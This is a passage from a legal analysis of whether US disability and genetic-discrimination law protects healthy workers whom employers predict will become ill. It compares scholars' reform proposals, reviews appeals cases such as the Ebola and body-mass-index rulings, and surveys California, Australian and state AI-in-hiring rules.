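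The objection that the law would cover everyone is stronger against Rothstein's proposal than against Hoffman's. Her amendment depends on what an employer believes, whereas his would cover anyone with a risk, which almost everybody has. His wording sets no minimum level of risk, and employers would owe everyone it covers more than fair treatment.

The fourth part also might not secure the accommodation he designed it to secure. The ADA requires employers to accommodate a person's known "physical or mental limitations," and Abrokwa points out that someone who is not yet impaired has no such limitation. On her reading, Congress would have to rewrite the duty to accommodate as well as the definition. She would not ask Congress to do that, because she worries that claims by healthy people for protection against becoming disabled may reinforce the stigma the ADA is meant to reduce. She prefers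 public health measures that protect everyone at once. For the player, that might mean a league-wide limit on contact during practice, which would help him without requiring him to prove anything about his back.

Rothstein also considers how soon the illness is expected, which Hoffman's amendment does not address. He discusses a rule, apparently modeled on the ADA's definition of a transitory impairment, that would let an employer consider an impairment expected within six months. An employer could claim a longer period if the job required it, for example because it involved lengthy training or a one-year posting to a remote place. The rule would not apply to seasonal or temporary work. If the club expected the player's back to fail within weeks, it might have a defense under this rule that it would lack under Hoffman's amendment.

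Like Hoffman, he thinks GINA covers too few kinds of biological test. He also recommends that states amend their disability and genetic discrimination laws along the same lines as the federal ones. A broader definition of genetic tests would not help the player.

### Abrokwa's draft

Abrokwa would turn to Congress last. She asks courts to read the existing Act more broadly, and if they find it ambiguous, she wants the EEOC and other agencies to clarify their regulations. She doubts such clarification would be enough, because the Supreme Court has reduced the weight judges give to agencies' interpretations and the agencies' current leaders may not favor a broad reading.

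If Congress does act, she would have it amend a different paragraph from the one Hoffman rewrites. Hoffman's chapter cites two paragraphs as the provision to broaden, but the phrase in her post fits only the first, the short definition of disability. The later paragraph requires a plaintiff suing under the "regarded as" provision to show that the employer acted because of "an actual or perceived" impairment. Unless Congress changed that paragraph too, an employer could argue that a predicted impairment is neither actual nor perceived.

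Abrokwa's main draft adds to that explanation. Under it, a person could qualify whether or not the impairment was going to restrict a major life activity later, and whether or not the employer thought it would. This wording may not achieve its purpose, because it allows the *limitation* to come later but still requires an actual or perceived impairment. That would help someone with early, symptomless disease, whom the "regarded as" provision already protects. The club could still reply that it perceived no impairment in the player.

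In a footnote, Hoffman offers wording that would serve him better, covering a person regarded as having an impairment "whether or not the impairment is a present impairment." She rejects it because it would also cover past impairments, which the second part of the definition already covers. This is a minor drawback, since repetition in a statute does less harm than a gap, and she allows that lawmakers may weigh this differently.

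Hoffman would also extend the ADA's protection for people who associate with someone who has a disability, so that it covers future relationships. In one of her hypothetical cases, an employer rejects an applicant because the applicant's spouse has a family history of cancer and may need care one day. Her amendment concerns forecasts about the worker's own health, and she does not discuss forecasts about relatives.

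### Stopping the collection

Hoffman, Rothstein and Abrokwa would all leave the worker to prove why the employer acted. Areheart and Roberts want to stop the employer from obtaining the information. They reviewed every available case from GINA's first ten years and found no successful claim of discrimination based on the results of a genetic test. Most of the successful cases involved unlawful requests for protected information. The request itself violates GINA, so a worker can win without showing that the employer used or even received the information.

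One of the two ways they see to extend this approach is that lawmakers could forbid employers to request, require or purchase information about any characteristic that discrimination law protects, including disability. This ban would not help the football player on its own, because a forecast about a healthy man is not information about a disability. It might help him if lawmakers also adopted Hoffman's amendment.

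Lawmakers could instead restrict certain kinds or sources of data, whatever the employer hoped to learn from them. Areheart and Roberts mention medical treatment, social media, internet searches and fitness trackers, and a general ban on information that is irrelevant to the job. A rule against tracking workers outside working hours would keep the player's sleep data from the club. But the club could probably still measure his speed and acceleration on the field, which are part of his work, and use them to make a forecast. He would then need Hoffman's ban on using the forecast.

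Such rules have a drawback that Hoffman's proposals avoid. She acknowledges in the football post that teams use the data largely to prevent injuries and plan better practices. Areheart and Roberts recognize that employees can benefit from disclosing information. GINA addresses a similar problem in workplace wellness programs by requiring the worker's written authorization and limiting the employer to group totals. Totals would be useless to a trainer trying to protect one player's back, so a football rule would need to let medical staff see individual results but withhold those results from the people who decide on contracts.

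Hoffman's 2019 article on predictive health analytics turns to the forecasting technology, and Rothstein cites it for the view that the technology needs regulation. Accuracy standards could protect the player from a careless forecast, but he would still lose his contract over a sound one unless the law also barred the club from acting on it.

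## How do courts and other statutes treat people who are expected to fall ill?

Three federal appeals courts have read the ADA as Hoffman does, ruling that it does not stop an employer from rejecting healthy people because it expects them to fall ill later. The two most detailed opinions date from 2019, after Hoffman proposed her amendment. Abrokwa argues that these courts misread the Act. If Abrokwa is right, judges could protect such people under the existing Act, and Hoffman's amendment would be unnecessary.

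### Fired before a flight to Ghana

In September 2014 Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist at a Massage Envy franchise in Tampa, asked for time off to visit her sister in Ghana, and a manager approved it. Three days before the trip, one of the owners, Ronald Wuchko, met with her and said he would fire her if she went. He feared that she would catch Ebola, which was then epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and "bring it home to Tampa and infect everyone." Lowe refused to cancel, and Wuchko fired her at that meeting. She went to Ghana, which had no confirmed cases that year, and did not catch Ebola.

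The EEOC sued, claiming that Massage Envy had regarded Lowe as disabled. The company replied that Wuchko had thought Lowe was healthy and feared only that she might become infected. A district court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the dismissal. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission versus STME, LLC*, Judge Hull (2019) wrote that the Act does not cover discrimination over "a potential future disability that a healthy person may experience later."

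Hull relied on the Act's wording. The "regarded as" provision refers to "such an impairment," meaning the impairment in the first part of the definition, and courts ask whether that impairment existed when the employer acted. A later paragraph requires the employer to have acted "because of an actual or perceived" impairment. In Hull's view, an employer cannot do that unless it perceives that the employee has the impairment. Congress told courts to read the definition broadly, but only as far as the Act's terms permit.

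The opinion also describes Lowe's risk as the result of "the voluntary conduct of overseas travel." A plaintiff whose retinal photograph showed a risk of disease might argue that the ruling doesn't apply to her because her risk didn't result from a voluntary act. The argument would probably fail, because Hull's points about the ADA's wording don't depend on Lowe's choice to travel.

Judge Jordan agreed with the result but thought that Wuchko, on the facts alleged, had engaged in the stereotyping the ADA was meant to prevent. Jordan wrote that the EEOC's reading "makes a lot of sense" as policy but could not override the statute's text.

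### Rejected over a body mass index

Ronald Shell's case is closer to what Hoffman fears, because it centered on a medical examination after a conditional job offer. Shell had worked at Chicago's Corwith rail yard since 1977 as a groundsman, driver and crane operator. His job ended in 2010, when the railway company BNSF took over the yard's operations from a contractor. BNSF invited the contractor's workers to apply for new jobs. On its medical questionnaire, Shell described his health as very good and reported no conditions. The physical examination found that he was 5 feet 10 inches tall and weighed 331 pounds, a body mass index of 47.5.

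BNSF refused to hire anyone with an index of 40 or more for work around heavy equipment. It reasoned that such people are much more likely to develop sleep apnea, diabetes and heart disease, any of which might suddenly make a crane operator lose consciousness. It told Shell it could reconsider if he lost a tenth of his weight and kept it off for six months. BNSF used a single measurement and a fixed cutoff rather than big data, but the logic was the same, since it rejected Shell because he belonged to a group with a higher risk of disease.

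Shell could not rely on his obesity because the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had ruled earlier in 2019 that obesity is an impairment only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it. He relied instead on the three illnesses BNSF feared he would develop. All three are impairments, but the company's medical officer did not believe that Shell had any of them. Judge Scudder (2019), in *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe R*, based the decision on the word "having." Scudder wrote that nobody would take a statement that BNSF regards Shell as having sleep apnea to mean that he will get it later.

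Scudder added that an impairment that does not exist yet can be "neither actual nor perceived." That goes too far, since the provision protects people who have no impairment but whose employers perceive one. The point about the word "having" is sounder because it concerns what the employer believes.

Because of the ruling, BNSF did not have to justify its cutoff. The company had also argued that business necessity required the rule, but the district court had refused to decide the case on that ground because BNSF had not shown that the risks were great enough. If the Act had covered Shell, BNSF would have needed better evidence. A safety rule for crane operators might qualify as a business necessity, but a rule meant only to save on health insurance would be harder to justify.

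In *Morriss v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2016), the Eighth Circuit had reached the same result for another applicant whom BNSF rejected under the same policy. The court distinguished an impairment from a physical characteristic that may eventually lead to one. One appeals court therefore already supported Hoffman's reading when her article appeared in 2017.

### Where the present ends

A person without symptoms may still have a present impairment. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), a dentist had refused to fill a cavity at his office for a woman who had HIV but no symptoms. The Supreme Court held that HIV is an impairment from the moment of infection because the virus immediately starts damaging white blood cells. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who disagreed with part of the decision, warned that counting possible future effects would make everyone with a genetic marker for a debilitating disease "disabled"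 now.

In 2020, the Sixth Circuit decided a case involving a genetic marker. Sherryl Darby, an administrative assistant at an Ohio day care company called Childvine, told her supervisor that she had breast cancer and needed a double mastectomy. At his request, she says, she moved the operation to the day after her 90-day probation ended. Childvine dismissed her effective the last day of probation, citing her attitude, dress code violations and "being unable to work." Her medical records later showed that she had never had cancer, but that she had a BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and that her doctor had found abnormal cells.

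The trial judge dismissed Darby's claim, treating her condition as one that might lead to a disability later. In *Sherryl Darby v. Childvine, Inc*, Judge Readler (2020) reversed the dismissal. The 2008 amendments list normal cell growth as a major life activity, and Darby had alleged that her cells were already growing abnormally enough to warrant surgery. But Readler agreed that a mutation that "merely predisposes" someone to cancer is not a disability. The court decided only that Darby's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue, and warned that she would need far more evidence later. Childvine contended that the BRCA1 protein repairs damaged DNA and has nothing to do with normal growth.

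Darby argued that she had an actual disability. She might have had a simpler claim under the "regarded as" provision, since she said she had told her supervisor that she had cancer. Readler also noted that she had not sued under GINA.

The Americans with Disabilities Act can protect a healthy applicant who was once injured. BNSF offered Russell Holt a job as a senior patrol officer, subject to a medical review. As Judge Gould recounts, Holt disclosed that he had injured two spinal discs four years earlier. His doctor, his chiropractor and the doctor hired by BNSF's subcontractor all found no current limitations, but BNSF still demanded an MRI at his own expense. Holt was in bankruptcy, did not get the MRI and lost the offer. In *EEOC v. BNSF* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had perceived a back impairment and had violated the Act by requiring Holt to pay for the MRI.

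Hoffman's football player resembles Holt if the club drops him because it thinks an old disc injury still affects his back. If the club has only sensor data showing a way of running that tends to precede back trouble, he resembles Shell. A well-advised club would therefore say it was worried about a future back problem, not an existing one.

Whether a condition counts as a disability or only a risk also depends on medical knowledge. Abrokwa discusses a jail inmate whose claim that prediabetes was a disability was rejected because he had not explained why it was more than a sign of risk. She points out that prediabetes already affects blood sugar, and thinks the inmate, who had no lawyer, could have avoided dismissal by explaining that. The same argument might help someone whose wrist movements reveal early Parkinson's disease. But under the "regarded as" provision the employer's belief matters,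 and an employer that buys a risk score may have no belief about whether the disease has begun.

### The EEOC's two positions

The EEOC has taken both sides of the question. Its 1995 compliance manual gives the example of an applicant whose genetic profile shows an increased susceptibility to colon cancer, but who has no symptoms and may never develop the disease. The employer learns of the susceptibility after making a conditional offer, worries about productivity, insurance costs and attendance, and withdraws the offer. According to the manual, the "regarded as" provision covers this applicant.

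The agency's interpretive guidance, however, excludes a "characteristic predisposition to illness or disease" from the meaning of impairment. Both appeals courts cited this exclusion against the EEOC in 2019. Scudder argued that if the impairment in the colon cancer example is the susceptibility, the manual contradicts the guidance, and if it is the cancer, the manual does not explain why rejecting someone who may get cancer amounts to treating that person as already having it.

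Abrokwa replies that the guidance defines which conditions are actual impairments, and the EEOC never argued that Lowe had one. The EEOC argued that Wuchko acted because of Ebola, which everyone agrees is an impairment. This reply removes the contradiction between the guidance and the manual, but it doesn't resolve Scudder's other objection. There must still be a reason in the Act to treat a feared cancer like a perceived one, as the manual does.

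### Abrokwa's reading of the present Act

Abrokwa points to the Dictionary Act, a federal law on how to read other federal laws. It provides that "words used in the present tense include the future as well as the present" unless the context indicates otherwise. Under that rule, the ADA's phrase "being regarded as having" an impairment would include being regarded as someone who will have one. The EEOC made the same argument in both 2019 cases.

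Hull answered that "being regarded as will be having" is extraordinarily awkward, and that the EEOC was looking at the wrong paragraph. Under the later paragraph, which defines the whole "regarded as" phrase, the test is whether someone "has been subjected" to a prohibited action because of an actual or perceived impairment. In Hull's view, that paragraph contains no present-tense verb for the Dictionary Act to extend into the future.

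Abrokwa objects that "has been subjected" fixes only when the employer acted, not when it expected the impairment to exist. She is right, but this only shows that the paragraph leaves the timing open. Her argument also requires "perceived impairment" to include an impairment that the employer merely foresees. The Dictionary Act doesn't support that reading, because "perceived" describes a noun and has no tense to extend. Her criticism of the Seventh Circuit is stronger. Scudder treated the ordinary meaning of the present tense as the "context" that displaces the Dictionary Act. If that were enough, the Dictionary Act would almost never apply, since present-tense words ordinarily refer to the present.

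She next compares the parts of the definition. The second part covers people with "a record of such an impairment." If "such an impairment" always meant one that exists when the employer acts, this part would protect only people who are still impaired, whom the first part already covers. But Congress meant it to protect people who have recovered, for example from cancer, so the phrase cannot have the fixed timing that Hull gave it. This defeats one of Hull's arguments, but it doesn't settle the meaning of "having," which appears only in the third part. Abrokwa concedes that the most instinctive reading of that word is "having now."

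Abrokwa also appeals to the Act's purpose. A 1990 House report explained that the provision covers people whom employers reject because of "myths, fears and stereotypes" about disability. A federal judge in New Hampshire noted in 1997 that fears usually concern the future, and added that a strict present-tense rule would let an employer reject an applicant with epilepsy who was not having a seizure at the time. That example is weak, because epilepsy is a present condition even between seizures. Abrokwa's own best point is about the incentives under the appeals courts' rule, which may make an employer liable for dismissing a worker after a diagnosis but not for acting on the same prejudice earlier.

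Most judges have not been persuaded that the ADA protects people who are expected to fall ill. During the COVID-19 pandemic, workers claimed that employers had regarded them as disabled because they were unvaccinated or might have been exposed to the virus. District courts in Florida, Hawaii, New York, Virginia and elsewhere rejected such claims between 2022 and 2024, several of them citing the Eleventh Circuit's Ebola ruling. But in 2022 a Florida court allowed a claim to proceed because the worker alleged that his employer thought he was actively infected. Abrokwa complains that several courts copied the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning without examining it, though she accepts that many of the pandemic claims would have failed anyway.

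Trial courts in the thirteen states of the Seventh, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits must follow those courts' rulings, so a healthy worker there who is expected to fall ill would be protected only if Congress, the Supreme Court or the appeals court itself changed the law. Elsewhere, a judge could still adopt Abrokwa's reading. Hoffman's premise that closing the gap requires a new statute is therefore not strictly true everywhere, but it predicts the decisions well.

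### California and Australia

California's rules look broader than the ADA. The state's employment regulations forbid discrimination over a condition that is "potentially disabling" or that an employer perceives to be. Their definition of a perceived potential disability covers anyone who the employer believes has, or once had, a health condition that is not disabling now but "may become a mental or physical disability." Abrokwa presents this as a law that already covers discrimination based on future disabilities.

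California's definition probably does not protect a person with no condition at all, because the employer must believe that the person has or has had a condition, even if its disabling effect lies in the future. Someone with a symptomless heart defect qualifies, and since 2008 the ADA has covered that person too. Shell might qualify if a California court accepted obesity as a "condition." Lowe, before her trip, had nothing that could become Ebola. The football player would have to persuade a court that an elevated risk is itself a condition. At least one federal court has also applied the ADA's "regarded as" standard to such California claims, which could subject them to the limits of the 2019 rulings.

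Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 goes further by defining disability to include one that "may exist in the future," so a person need not have any condition now. The Act mentions genetic predisposition as only one possible reason, so the definition could also cover a disability predicted from a retinal photograph or a shopping history. This definition comes closest to what Hoffman wants, and "may exist" avoids the problem with her word "likely."

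### Notice when employers use AI

Recent American rules on AI in hiring do more to advance Hoffman's second proposal, written notice, than her first. The EEOC published guidance in 2022 on how the ADA applies to hiring software, but removed it from its website in early 2025 after the change of administration. The guidance dealt mainly with applicants who already have disabilities, so its removal matters little to healthy people who are predicted to fall ill.

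Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. This duty depends on whether the employer uses AI, while the one Hoffman proposes would depend on what data the employer uses. An Illinois employer must disclose AI software that ranks résumés even if the software uses no health information, but the rule does not cover a manager who buys a data broker's list and reads it himself.

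California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. Those records could help a rejected applicant prove why the employer rejected them, provided the applicant suspects something and sues. Separate rules from the state's privacy agency will require many larger businesses, starting in January 2027, to give notice before they use automated technology in place of human judgment to make hiring decisions.

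Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, came closer to solving the problem that Hoffman's notice does not solve. An employer that rejected someone with the help of a high-risk AI system would have had to disclose the main reasons for the rejection and the kind and source of the data the system used. An applicant could have learned that he was rejected because of a purchased health score. The legislature later postponed the law's start.
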